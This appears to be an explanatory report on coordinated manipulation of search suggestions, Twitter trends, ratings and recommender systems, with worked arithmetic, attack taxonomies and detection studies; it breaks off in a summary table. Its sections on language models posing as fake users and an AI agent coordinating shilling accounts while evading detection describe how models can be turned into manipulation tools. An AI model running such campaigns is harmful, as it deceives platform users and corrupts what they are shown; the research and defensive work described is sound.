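# Coordinated manipulation of search suggestions, recommendations and rankings, and whether design can prevent it

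## What does it mean to game a system that learns from its users?

Search engines, online shops, streaming services and review sites base what they show each person partly on what other people have done. A search box completes a half-typed query with queries that earlier users typed. A music service continues a playlist with songs that tend to follow similar songs in other people's playlists. A review site sorts hotels by their guests' average rating. AI assistants with search are the newest system of this kind. They use a language model to retrieve web pages and write one answer from them, usually with citations. The results in all these systems depend on what the public does and publishes, so people can try to change them by doing or publishing things solely for that purpose.

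In this report, the platform is the organisation that runs the system. A signal is anything the system counts as evidence of relevance or quality, such as a query, a click, a rating, a link or the words on a page. Organic input comes from people who act on their own interests and are not trying to change the result. A manipulator supplies input to change what the system shows to others. This is usually coordinated input, meaning queries, ratings, accounts or pages that look independent but follow a common plan.

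### From signals to a list

Most of these systems collect candidates, score them, sort them and show the top few. For search suggestions, the candidates are past queries. Google describes its autocomplete predictions as common searches that match what the user has begun to type, adjusted for language, location, trending interest and the user's own past searches. Microsoft researchers Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* that users' searches directly shape suggestions because the suggestions come from the query log. One way to manipulate suggestions is therefore to submit fake queries.

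Web ranking uses more kinds of signal. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the words on the page, links from other prominent websites, freshness, the searcher's location, and aggregated data on how people interact with results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 3 Pillars Of Search Ranking Via DOJ Documents* reproduces an exhibit from Google's antitrust trial that describes those interactions as "what users say about the document" and includes clicks, attention and follow-up queries. The exhibit does not prove that clicks enter the ranking formula directly, because Google may use them only to check how well its formulas work.

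Recommenders have traditionally used collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on the ratings or behaviour of similar people. Many music services now use models that also learn from the order of songs. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes one that the streaming service Deezer deployed. A neural network turns each song into a list of numbers (a vector) and combines the vectors of a playlist's songs into one. The system then multiplies the playlist's vector with that of each candidate song to get a similarity score, and recommends the K songs with the highest scores. Training raises the score of songs that often follow similar sequences in real playlists. The cut-off at K matters a great deal for manipulation because songs below it get no exposure. A small increase in score can therefore greatly increase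 the exposure of a song just below the cut-off, but has no effect on one far down the list.

AI assistants are open to much of the same manipulation. Google tells site owners that its AI answers rely on its ordinary ranking systems, and that the model sends out several related queries, retrieves pages from the search index and composes a response from their text. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports a BBC investigation in which misleading pages influenced such answers.

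Platforms leave the signals open to anyone because they have to rely on strangers for information they lack, such as which hotel is good. Anybody can type a query, open an account or put up a page. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) attributes the vulnerability of recommenders to this openness, and adds that the data they learn from is usually public too, so a manipulator can study it before acting.

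New identities are often easy to create. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes three strategic threats: users with a bad reputation who start again under a new name, users who give careless or dishonest feedback, and users who invent identities to supply feedback about themselves. An invented identity of the last kind is called a Sybil, one of several fake accounts that a single manipulator controls. Adding fake user profiles to a recommender, to promote a chosen item or demote one, is called a shilling attack. The fake profiles typically also rate unrelated items so that they resemble real users. Manipulators can also demote an item by promoting its rivals, because a list has a fixed number of places.

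### Four ways to get forty good ratings

Suppose a small hotel gains forty five-star ratings in a month. A film may have made the town fashionable and brought more guests, which is organic popularity. The owner may have replaced the beds, which is an honest improvement, or rewritten the hotel's listing so that it appeared in more searches, which is a kind of optimisation that platforms permit. The owner may also have bought the ratings. In all four cases, the platform's log would contain forty accounts, each with a date and a five-star rating.

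Hazen and colleagues write that when a derogatory suggestion appears beside a politician's name, it is often unclear whether trolls coordinated to put it there or many people who dislike the politician searched for the same thing. Bad news about a public figure produces a spike in hostile queries without any coordination.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, offer a formal test that separates some of these cases. Write Y for the quality the platform cares about and Ŷ for the score its rule assigns. People who know the rule change their features (their ratings, links or wording) in whatever way brings the best score after subtracting the cost of the change. If the change raises Y along with Ŷ, they have improved. If it moves Ŷ and leaves Y where it was, they have gamed the rule. For a whole population, one takes the average of Y after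 everyone has responded and subtracts the average of Y before:

improvement = E[Y after responding to the rule] − E[Y before]

Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and gaming otherwise. Classical work in this field assumes that responses never change true quality, which makes every response gaming by definition. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) relaxes that assumption.

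Whether people are gaming a rule or improving depends on cause and effect, which may be unknown. Miller and colleagues use the example of an employer who screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who rush to contribute are improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if skilled people merely happen to contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve such a causal inference problem.

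In the hotel example, the test correctly counts the bought ratings as gaming and the new beds as a real improvement. The film is not a response to the rule at all. The test gives an odd result for optimisation, however. A better-written listing raises the score without changing the rooms, so it counts as gaming even if the old listing undersold the hotel and the new score is more accurate. Platforms define gaming differently.

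Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the trade name for writing and placing web content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for sites that want to appear in AI answers. It welcomes original content, pages its software can read, and accurate business details. It advises against making a separate page for every possible phrasing of a question, and treats such pages as spam if the owner made them primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Google explicitly extended its spam rules to AI responses on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

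These rules depend heavily on words like "primarily", which refer to purpose, and logs don't record purpose. A few rules avoid this problem. Google accepts bought links as a normal part of advertising if the site tags them with code that marks them as sponsored or tells the search engine not to follow them. The rule forbids paid links only when they can raise the linked site's ranking.

### Where people dispute the line

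In 2003 the columnist Dan Savage, angry at US senator Rick Santorum's remarks about homosexuality, had his readers vote on an obscene new meaning for the senator's name and put the winner on a website. Readers, bloggers and journalists linked to the site, and for most of a decade it was Google's top result for "Santorum", above the senator's own page. Gillespie (2017) uses the case in *Algorithmically recognizable* to argue that the distinction between genuine signals and gaming is "arbitrary but conventional". Activists rally supporters to link, companies urge customers to post, and writers send their articles to friends. Links from people who simply came across a page are supposedly the ideal, but they may be increasingly rare. The argument is strongest where real people coordinate and mean what they express, and much weaker where one person poses as many.

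Baumann and Mendler-Dünner describe a method for fans who want to promote a little-known artist. Each fan adds one agreed song to a playlist they already own, at a position chosen to influence the recommender most. The researchers tested this by training Deezer's model on a public set of Spotify playlists. A collective with as few as 60 playlists could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as expected from its share of the training data, while inserting it at a fixed position was largely ineffective. The strategy uses no fake accounts and leaves recommendations of other songs largely unchanged, so they call it effective "while not necessarily being adversarial". Yet the playlists look independent and follow a common plan, which makes them coordinated input. Whether a platform would have to treat these fans as manipulators depends on whether it forbids coordination or only fake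 identities.

The most consequential dispute concerns news sites. Since 2024, Google has had a policy against third-party content placed on a trusted website mainly to benefit from that site's standing in search, known in the trade as parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports publishers' reply that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of revenue. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It said the policy affects a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money, as quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

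After Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), whether a page is treated as manipulation can depend on where the searcher is. Since 30 August 2026, penalties that human reviewers impose under this policy affect results only for people searching outside the European Economic Area. For people searching inside it, Google may instead rank the disputed section separately from the rest of the site.

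Google's worked examples show how subtle the judgement is. Google would probably not act against a coupon section that a newspaper runs with a partner if the paper curates it, links to it from the front page and takes responsibility for it. Outside the EEA, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that a business publication copied from a marketplace and did not link to from any other page. Reviewers weigh design, quality, authorship and duplication, and no single factor decides a case.

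### Thin data

How much a given amount of manipulation achieves depends heavily on how much organic input is already there. Take an item with 40 honest ratings that average 3.2 stars, and add 20 fake fives. The total goes from 128 stars to 228, over 60 ratings, and the average rises to 3.8. Now add the same 20 fives to an item with 5,000 ratings and the same average. It moves to 3.207, which a site that displays one decimal place still shows as 3.2. In general, k fake fives on top of n honest ratings with average r raise the average by

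k(5 − r) / (n + k)

so lifting the larger item to 3.8 would take 2,500 fakes. Thin data is the condition of the smaller item: a query, item or subject with so little organic input that a small addition changes the result.

Sparse data is common. Nearly half of the tracks in the playlists that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied occur only once, and every new product starts with no ratings. The equivalent in search is a data void, a term Hazen and colleagues borrow for a topic on which the available material is scarce or poor.

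The arithmetic understates the danger when ratings also affect which items get attention. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated 50 items of varying quality, each starting with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews. More honest users arrived one at a time and mostly chose to review items with high displayed averages. A single malicious reviewer gave five stars to the worst item and one star to the best. Because those two ratings redirected later reviewers, they did the most damage when honest reviews were scarce and much less when reviews were plentiful. In preliminary runs, rating many items dishonestly did less harm than targeting only these two. The model is deliberately minimal and does not simulate a real platform, but Fujisaki and Yang also cite an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor in which tiny changes to early ratings had large later effects.

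### What "designed out" could mean

This report tests the claim that engineers cannot make such gaming impossible, and can only remove the incentive for it or detect its pattern. Intuitively, a platform could make itself immune by ignoring all input from strangers, but then it would learn nothing. If it does respond to strangers, it must respond in the same way to a genuine input and a false one that matches it in every recorded detail. Whether this can be proved as a theorem depends on exact assumptions. The argument also leaves some room for design to help, because a perfect imitation may take a lot of money or effort, and a system can respond only slightly to an input.

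So "designed out" could mean at least four things, and the twenty fake fives would meet a different fate under each:

- Manipulation is impossible. No false input changes the result in the manipulator's favour, and the fives do nothing. A narrower version asks only that a rule be sybilproof, meaning that nobody can gain by creating extra identities, though a person might still gain by lying from one account.
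- Its effect is bounded. The fives move the average, but only up to an influence limit, a cap on how far one account, or any number of new accounts, can move a result.
- It does not pay. The fives may work perfectly well, but accounts, effort and the risk of punishment cost more than the extra sales bring in.
- It is reliably caught. The platform finds the fives and removes them, ideally before many people have seen the inflated score.

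Judging whether detection is reliable requires two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are manipulated, and recall is the share of manipulated cases that the platform flags. A detector that flags 100 accounts, 80 of them fake, on a site with 400 fakes has a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%. Both numbers require agreement on what counts as manipulation, so counting Savage's readers or the playlist fans as manipulators could raise or lower a detector's score without any change in the software.

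A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A cap on influence may hold exactly and still leave manipulation profitable, if the small movement it allows is enough to move an item into the visible list. A neglected forum with no limits may attract no manipulators because there is nothing to win. The claim is that manipulation can't be made impossible, though it may lose its incentive or be detected. It doesn't address limits on influence.

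## How do fake queries get into search suggestions?

When someone types the first few letters or words of a query, known as a prefix, the search engine finds past queries that match it and ranks them mainly by how often people have submitted them. Some systems count only recent searches, so a query about last night's game can overtake one that was popular last year.

Google adjusts suggestions to the user's location and other factors, so people in different cities may see different suggestions when they type the same words. A manipulator who wants customers in one city may therefore need searches that come from that city. Google can also predict individual words and phrases from word patterns across the web, so planted pages might influence suggestions as well as planted queries.

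Filters then remove some candidates. Google's automated systems look for predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and its staff remove any that get through, along with close variations. According to Hazen and colleagues, filters usually rely on lists of blocked terms and queries, templates such as a person's name followed by an insult, and machine-learning models. Removing a suggestion frees its place for the next candidate, which may be just as bad. One remedy is an "N-strike rule", which removes all suggestions for a prefix if the filters catch N or more of its top candidates.

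Fake queries get into suggestions when the search engine counts searches. Most of the filters look for offensive content, so they are unlikely to stop an inoffensive fake query, such as one that names a plumber.

### How many searches it takes

The number of fake searches needed to plant a suggestion depends heavily on how common the prefix is. As an invented example, take a search engine that shows the five matching queries with the most searches over the past week and has no other defences. For a rare prefix, perhaps the start of a question about an unusual make of boiler, the fifth suggestion gets 300 searches a week. A manipulator could take its place with 301 fake searches, which 43 people could supply by searching once a day. For a common prefix, such as "cheap flights", the fifth suggestion gets 300,000 searches a week, so taking its place would require nearly 43,000 people searching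 once a day.

The rare prefix also reaches fewer people, but people who type something very specific are often closer to buying. Misspelled queries attract manipulators too, according to Hazen and colleagues, because fewer people type them and there is less competition.

The counting period matters too. If organic searches arrive evenly, a shorter period lowers the number of fakes needed to overtake the fifth suggestion:

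| Counting period | Rare prefix | Common prefix |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 301 | 300,001 |
| One day | 43 | 42,858 |
| One hour | 2 | 1,786 |

Counting queries over a short period helps a search engine pick up breaking news, but it also lets a small burst of fake queries create a suggestion. Those queries stop counting once the period has passed, so the manipulator has to keep sending more unless real users start searching for the same phrase.

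### How real clicks keep a planted suggestion alive

They may well take over, because clicking a suggestion submits it as a query. Suppose 5,000 people a week type the rare prefix and see the planted suggestion in fifth place. If 4% of them click it, they add 200 real searches, and the manipulator needs only 101 fakes to stay above 300. If 7% click it, the real searches come to 350 and the manipulator can stop. With N viewers, a click rate of c and a rival query at T searches a week, the number of fakes needed is roughly

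T − cN

so the suggestion sustains itself once c is greater than T/N, which is 6% here. T may also fall, since the query that lost its place no longer gets clicks from people who would have seen it in the list.

On its sales page, NetReputation, a company that sells changes to search suggestions, similarly says that unpleasant suggestions persist because people who see a name followed by "arrested" click out of curiosity, which makes the suggestion more popular. The page includes no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. A search engine could weaken this feedback loop by giving less weight to searches that began with a click on a suggestion. Google does not say on its help page whether it does this.

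The loop also makes it harder to separate organic searches from coordinated ones. A few months after a successful campaign, most logged searches for the phrase may come from real people who saw the suggestion and were curious.

### The trade in 2017

Much of the public evidence about this trade comes from *Game of Missuggestions* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo between February and May 2017, interviewed sellers, and bought a campaign from one of them.

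In the supply chain they describe, a client tells a seller which words users will type, which suggestion should appear and for how long. The seller pays people to run the searches or uses software to generate them. Users who choose the suggestion see the client's site prominently in the results. The client makes money from their visits by selling a product, passing the traffic on for a commission, or sending people to malware or a phishing page.

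Sellers spread the fake searches over many people and machines to avoid detection. iXiala, a Chinese seller, supplied a script that Wang and colleagues found on around 10,000 websites. The script made visitors' browsers submit queries in the background. Clients of another seller, Seopmb, earned points by running software that searched for other clients' phrases.

The researchers bought the service themselves from an American firm that listed it at $370 a month. Hired people searched for the agreed phrase, clicked through to a website the researchers had set up, and clicked a link there. The site recorded 102 machines in 78 locations and an average of 5.4 visits a day, or about 38 a week. Within a month the phrase was first in the suggestion list. The weekly visits were far below the 301 searches in the invented example, though the site could not record anyone who searched without clicking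 through. One purchase is also weak evidence about more competitive phrases.

### Finding planted suggestions from outside

Wang and colleagues had no access to query logs, which platforms can use to look for coordination among searchers. They relied instead on the fact that it is much easier to send fake queries than to fill many reputable websites with pages about an obscure product. A planted suggestion will therefore tend to name something that other websites rarely connect with the words the user typed.

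The detector first compares the words of the prefix and the suggestion, without running any searches. It represents each word as a vector learned from Wikipedia, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. It then measures how far apart the two phrases are, and also checks for very rare words. For "online backup free download", both "norton" and "strongvault" looked suspicious at this point, because neither word has much to do with backups in ordinary text.

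For the suspicious pairs only, the detector then runs one search with the suggestion and one without it. Norton, a well-known software brand, appeared often in the top 20 results for the plain phrase. Strongvault was absent even from the top 100, and the site it promoted led to malware. To compare the two result lists, Wang and colleagues use a score that gives the most weight to the top places:

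similarity = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

Here A(d) is the share of the top d websites that the two lists have in common, and p is 0.9. The score is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. It averaged 0.08 for known planted suggestions and 0.33 for legitimate ones. The detector combines the score with other signs, such as how many results the search engine finds and how popular the sites are.

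The word comparison narrowed 114 million prefix-suggestion pairs to about 1 million, and the comparison of search results flagged about 460,000 of those. Running searches for every pair was about as accurate but took roughly 94 times as long.

Wang and colleagues reported over 383,000 manipulated suggestions across the three search engines. These made up at least 0.48% of the suggestions they collected from Google, compared with 0.37% for Bing and 0.2% for Yahoo. About one in six of the manipulated suggestions on Google ranked among the top three. Loans were the worst category, with manipulated suggestions on about 4% of prefixes. Google had banned advertisements for payday loans, so planted suggestions gave lenders a way around the ban.

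Manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the data cover only three months and some suggestions must have appeared before that period or remained after it.

They also estimated what a suggestion was worth to the client. The average manipulated suggestion had 584 searches a month, 71.3% of searchers click on some result, and a click cost advertisers $0.23:

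584 × 0.713 × $0.23 ≈ $95 a month

This figure is rough. It could be too high, because it counts every click on the results page as the client's and the 584 searches may include the manipulators' own. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any benefit from people who see the name in the list and don't click. Sellers quoted prices from $1 a day in China to a flat $2,500 in the United States, so by this measure the average client of an American firm would have lost money (a later section covers whether manipulation pays). The sellers' own figures are also doubtful. iXiala reported earning $569,000 a week from 465,000 suggestions, or about $1.22 each, which is less than its list price for a single day.

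### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers trained the detector on 150 planted suggestions that manipulation companies had posted online to advertise their work, and 300 legitimate ones from the top suggestions for popular keywords. They checked both sets by hand. In tests on these examples, the detector had 96.2% precision and 95.6% recall. The researchers then inspected 1,000 of the pairs it had flagged among the 114 million, and judged 95.4% of them to be manipulated.

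That last check is not fully independent of the detector, because both look for almost the same signs of manipulation. The reviewers checked whether a suggestion promoted something too obscure to stand out in the ordinary results, and whether it conflicted with what the user had set out to find. Both the detector and the reviewers could therefore wrongly flag a new product whose real fans search for it before many web pages cover it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify that the suggestions they caught were manipulated. The detector's recall outside the labelled examples is also unknown. The 0.48% is best read as an estimate of how many suggestions looked like known planted ones, and calling it "at least" 0.48% is too strong.

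The study covered mainly English suggestions, and it missed personalised lists because the researchers cleared their search history after each query. A method that looks for obscure names would probably miss an insult made of everyday words. It would also miss demotion, where an unwelcome suggestion moves down the list and nothing strange appears. Companies also sell demotion. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* describes companies that offer to pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to search by hand until an embarrassing suggestion drops.

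### Since then

Later measurements are scarce. In 2020 Hazen and colleagues still cited Wang's estimate of roughly 0.5%. Repeating the study on Google may now be harder. In October 2026 the rank-tracking company Nozzle reported in *Poisoned Google SERPs* that Google had been giving automated trackers normal-looking results pages with the results swapped out. Nozzle classed 22.6% of 29.9 million pages as altered, with a peak of 43.5% on 30 September. Montti (2026) writes in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* that Google may be trying to deter AI companies from copying its results. The swapping affects results pages rather than suggestions, but Wang's detector needs accurate results pages for its final comparison.

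Google changed autocomplete in 2018 to deal with spam and manipulation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Autocomplete Predictions Work*. Google's current published rules for suggestions are mostly about content. For example, they exclude predictions that take a position for or against a politician, link a named person with disparaging terms, or make poorly supported accusations of serious wrongdoing. The rules specific to autocomplete don't list manipulation, but Google's general search policies also apply.

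Rules about content let Google remove an insult to a politician without working out whether trolls coordinated to put it there. They also take away much of the reward for planting one. But they do nothing about planted suggestions that promote a plumber or a backup program, because those aren't offensive.

### Trending lists

A trending list also ranks phrases by recent activity, but over minutes or hours, so by the arithmetic above a short burst should be enough. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how manipulators faked grassroots support, or "astroturfed", on Twitter (now X) in Turkey. Twitter refreshed its list of trends every five minutes from recent tweets. A manipulator had hundreds of accounts post the same keyword at about the same moment, each with a few random dictionary words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and then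 delete the tweets. The keyword still trended because Twitter's algorithm did not check for deletions. In 71% of the cases with exact timings, the manipulators had deleted every tweet before the keyword reached the list.

The researchers confirmed the method by signing up their own account to a scheme that promised free followers and collected passwords. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 such tweets. They then searched a public 1% sample of all tweets, which included deletion notices, for trends with at least four deleted tweets of this kind, equivalent to roughly 400 across all tweets. On labelled trends, their rule had 100% precision and 98.9% recall. This result is unusually good and depends on how peculiar the pattern is.

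The study found over 19,000 fake keywords and 108,000 participating accounts between 2015 and 2019. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47% of Turkey's daily top five Twitter trends on average. They typically appeared about five minutes after the tweets promoting them, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. Since the sample contained only 1% of tweets, the true share of fake trends may have been higher.

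Real users then kept some of these trends going, much as real clicks can sustain a planted suggestion. In September 2018 manipulators pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto the list, which caused a national controversy. The tweets that started it were gone by the time several academic papers treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling.

Some of the accounts were bots, and others belonged to real people whose passwords the manipulators had obtained. Twitter could not simply ban the real people, because they were victims. The same groups of accounts promoted betting sites and rival political parties, which suggests that the manipulators were selling their services to anyone.

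Twitter could have ignored deleted tweets when it computed trends, or penalised keywords that had many of them, as Elmas and colleagues recommended. Either change would have been straightforward to engineer and would have solved part of the problem by stopping manipulators from hiding the evidence before anyone saw it. But they could still have created fake trends by leaving the tweets up, as some in Turkey had already done.

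Twitter mostly removed accounts instead. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, extended the record to 212,000 accounts and counted at least six mass purges from June 2018 onwards. After a large purge in late 2021, the fake share of the top five trends fell from an average of 30% to 10% by March 2022, but it was back to 20% by November. Accounts that hadn't attacked before began to do so soon after the purges, and many of them were already old. Among the accounts that still existed in February 2023, 65% had first attacked more than a year after they were created. Elmas infers that the manipulators kept older accounts in reserve or bought them from suppliers who did. The attacks continued in April 2023, a month before Turkey's general election, when the fake share of trends ranged from 9% to 35%.

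## How many fake accounts does it take to move a recommendation?

The number of fake accounts needed varies widely. In one simulation, 25 fake accounts put about eight of a manipulator's chosen films into the average user's top 40. In another, about 800 fake accounts got a product in front of roughly a dozen more people. Much of the difference comes from how the recommender turns ratings into recommendations.

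### How a fake neighbour gains weight

The oldest form of collaborative filtering looks for a person's nearest neighbours, the users whose past ratings most resemble theirs. To predict what Alice will think of a film, it averages her neighbours' ratings of that film and gives closer neighbours more weight. Suppose two genuine neighbours, each with a weight of 0.6, gave the film 2 stars. The prediction is 2, so the film stays off Alice's list. A manipulator now adds three fake accounts that resemble Alice more closely, with a weight of 0.9 each, and they all give the film 5 stars:

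(2 × 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0.9 × 5) / (2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9) = 15.9 / 3.9 ≈ 4.1

The prediction depends heavily on how closely the fakes resemble Alice. If the three fakes each had a weight of only 0.2, the prediction would be 3.0, whereas a single fake with a weight of 0.9 would raise it to 3.3. Thousands of other people may have rated the film, but only the ratings from Alice's neighbours count.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, gives an example in which one fake profile copies Alice's ratings exactly, so its correlation with her is 1.0, and gives the target book the highest possible rating. The most similar genuine user has a correlation of 0.97 with her and gave the book the lowest rating. If the recommender uses only the nearest neighbour, the fake profile changes its prediction from the lowest rating to the highest. Using three neighbours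 doesn't help, because two of the three are fake.

Real systems add refinements, and some of them help the manipulator. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied a version that their research group had used on its own film site, MovieLens. It counts how far each neighbour's rating lies above or below that neighbour's usual rating:

prediction = Alice's average + Σ[w × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] / Σw

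An account that gives 5 stars to everything therefore contributes nothing, so fake accounts need ordinary-looking ratings for other films. The system also gives less weight to neighbours who have rated few of the same films as Alice, since two people can easily agree on three films by chance. A fake account can exploit this by rating every film on the site, which gives it more overlap with Alice than almost any real person has.

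Neighbours must also have rated the film in question, so a film with eight ratings has at most eight genuine neighbours. Even on a site with thousands of active users, 25 fake neighbours would outnumber them.

Another version compares films instead of people. To predict Alice's rating of the target film, it finds films with a similar pattern of ratings and averages the ratings Alice gave them. The fake accounts' 5-star ratings can affect only which films count as similar. If Alice has never given any film more than 3 stars, no number of fake accounts can raise the prediction above 3.

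Many newer recommenders learn a short list of numbers, called factors, for each user and each item. They predict a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In a simplified example with two factors, Alice might have (1.5, 0.5) and a film (1, 1), which gives a prediction of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Fake users with tastes similar to Alice's end up with similar numbers. When they give the film 5 stars, training mainly raises its first number, because that number has the most effect on their predicted ratings. If it goes from 1 to 2.5, Alice's prediction rises to 4.25. For Bob, whose numbers are (0.5, 1.5), the prediction rises only from 2 to 2.75. Here too, fake accounts are more effective when they resemble the intended audience. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) looks for this kind of shift in an item's numbers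 as a sign of false ratings.

### What the manipulator has to know

Researchers classify shilling attacks largely by the information the attacker needs. In the usual promotion attack, every fake profile gives the target the highest rating, and the classes differ in how the profiles rate other items.

| Attack | What the manipulator must know | How the fakes rate other items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The typical rating across the site | Randomly around that rating |
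| Average | The average rating of each item | Randomly around each item's average |
| Bandwagon | Which items are popular | Top marks for popular items, random ratings for some others |
| Segmented | What the intended audience likes | Top marks for those items, bottom marks for some others |
| Consistency | What the intended audience likes and dislikes | Steady high ratings for what they like, varying ratings for the rest |
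| Perfect knowledge | The exact distribution of ratings | As real users do |

Most of this information is easy to get, because many sites display average ratings and anyone can find out which films are popular. Burke and colleagues doubt that a manipulator could manage a perfect knowledge attack in practice. They designed the consistency attack for systems that compare items, where the target needs the same pattern of ratings as the items Alice likes. In their constructed example, five fake profiles raise the similarity between the target and Alice's favourite book from −0.78 to 0.77.

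Some later attacks require the recommender's internal parameters, which outsiders rarely have. In others, the attacker trains an imitation of the recommender on public data and practises on that instead.

### The experiment of 2004

Lam and Riedl tested random and average attacks on nearly a million MovieLens ratings by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who rated every film and gave top marks to 22 target films. Half of the target films had fewer than 100 genuine ratings.

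Under the method that compares people, users' top 40 lists contained an average of 0.57 target films before the attack. That rose to about 7.9 after an average attack with 25 fake accounts, and to about 11.5 with 100. The random attack was weaker, raising the number to about 4.6 with 25 fake accounts. An average attack probably works better because its ratings follow the general opinion of each film, which gives the fake accounts something in common with most users.

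The method that compares films resisted the attacks much better. Under that method, the average top 40 contained 0.24 target films before any attack, and no promotion attack raised this above 0.8. When 100 random fakes tried to demote the target films by giving them the lowest rating, the films' appearances increased by 333%. Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

A colleague suggested that the method that compares people was vulnerable because it used only 20 neighbours, which fake accounts could easily displace. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours and found the system slightly easier to manipulate.

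These attacks were crude, since Lam and Riedl made no effort to hide the fake accounts and a user who has rated all 3,404 films is easy to spot. The researchers also looked for shilling on the live MovieLens site, because a long-standing user was convinced that people were promoting new films this way, but they found no evidence of it.

### Language models as fake users

A language model can invent a fake user without any of the platform's data, because it can already describe roughly what sort of person buys a large gaming monitor. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, gave GPT-4o-mini a target product's title and category and had it describe somebody who would like it. The model then played that person, choosing other products from batches that the recommender displayed, then rating and reviewing them. Where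 the recommender also used reviews, the model worked the target product's features into them, so a review of a games controller might mention "peripheral devices" and an "immersive" experience.

With fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, a language model's attack put the target in the top ten for 18.9% of users on a set of Amazon book ratings, compared with 10.0% for a random attack. A segmented attack, which follows a simple fixed rule, also reached 18.9%, and on pet supplies it beat the language model by 11.6% to 9.3%. The language model's results were more consistent across recommenders. Against a neural recommender on books, it reached 5.5%, compared with 2.0% for the segmented attack. Gu and colleagues do not report how often the targets appeared before the attack, so the change in exposure is unclear.

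Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, went further and had a language model coordinate the whole campaign. The model directs the fake accounts over 18 rounds and gives each account a role in every round. An account may test how the platform reacts, rate ordinary items as cover, promote the target or do nothing. The model checks the platform's recommendations to the fake accounts to see whether the target is rising. If the platform seems to be ignoring the ratings, the model slows down. It also rests accounts that look suspicious, for example because they have rated too many of the same items as the other fakes.

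On MovieLens-100K, a public dataset with 943 users, the coordinated attack raised the share of test users with an unpopular film in their top ten from 0.18% to 4.0%. The best rival attack reached about 1.4%. This threefold lead is weak evidence for the value of coordination, because it shrank to about 20% in a separate comparison where the rival agent attacks used the same language model as the coordinated one. With Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, the coordinated attack reached 4.2% and its closest rival 3.5%. The choice of language model made more difference, as the coordinated attack reached only 2.2% with the small model Gemma 2 2B.

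In one test, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of fake accounts from 0.5% to 3% of users, and more accounts brought more exposure. That range would be between 5 and 28 accounts on this dataset. They do not give the number of fake accounts for their main results.

Some recommenders are themselves language models, which read the titles of things a person has bought or used and predict the next one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, attacked one of these without access to its parameters or instructions. They trained a smaller model to imitate it, using a fifth of the interaction data, and used that model to design plausible histories for the fake accounts. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the title of the item they were promoting in the style of popular products. On Amazon Beauty, the share of users shown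 the item in their top ten rose almost fourfold, but only from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. If those rates held for all 40,226 people in the dataset, about 800 fake accounts would have raised the audience from 4 people to 16. On Goodreads, a site for readers, the share stayed at zero.

*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent effect, from an attack on a recommender that reads both text and images. The paper assumes that the manipulator controls 0.1% of the existing accounts, about 39 on Amazon Clothing, rather than adding new ones. These accounts post altered text and images about the target product. The method averages the vectors of the best-selling products in the same category, then makes small edits to the text and the images in turn, each chosen to move the target's vector closer to that average. The attack moved the target from nobody's top 20 to the top 20 of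 72% of users.

The text and images have to change together, because the recommender combines them and an unaltered image partly cancels out an altered description. When Guan and colleagues altered the two separately, exposure was 56%. The full attack got the product to 12% in the top five, while three older attacks that only added false interactions left it below 1%. But the experiments used image features that software had extracted in advance, so a real manipulator would also have to make photographs that produce the altered features.

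| Attack | Real users in the data | Fake or hijacked accounts | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl, average attack | 7,463 | 100 | 0.57 target films per top 40 | About 11.5 |
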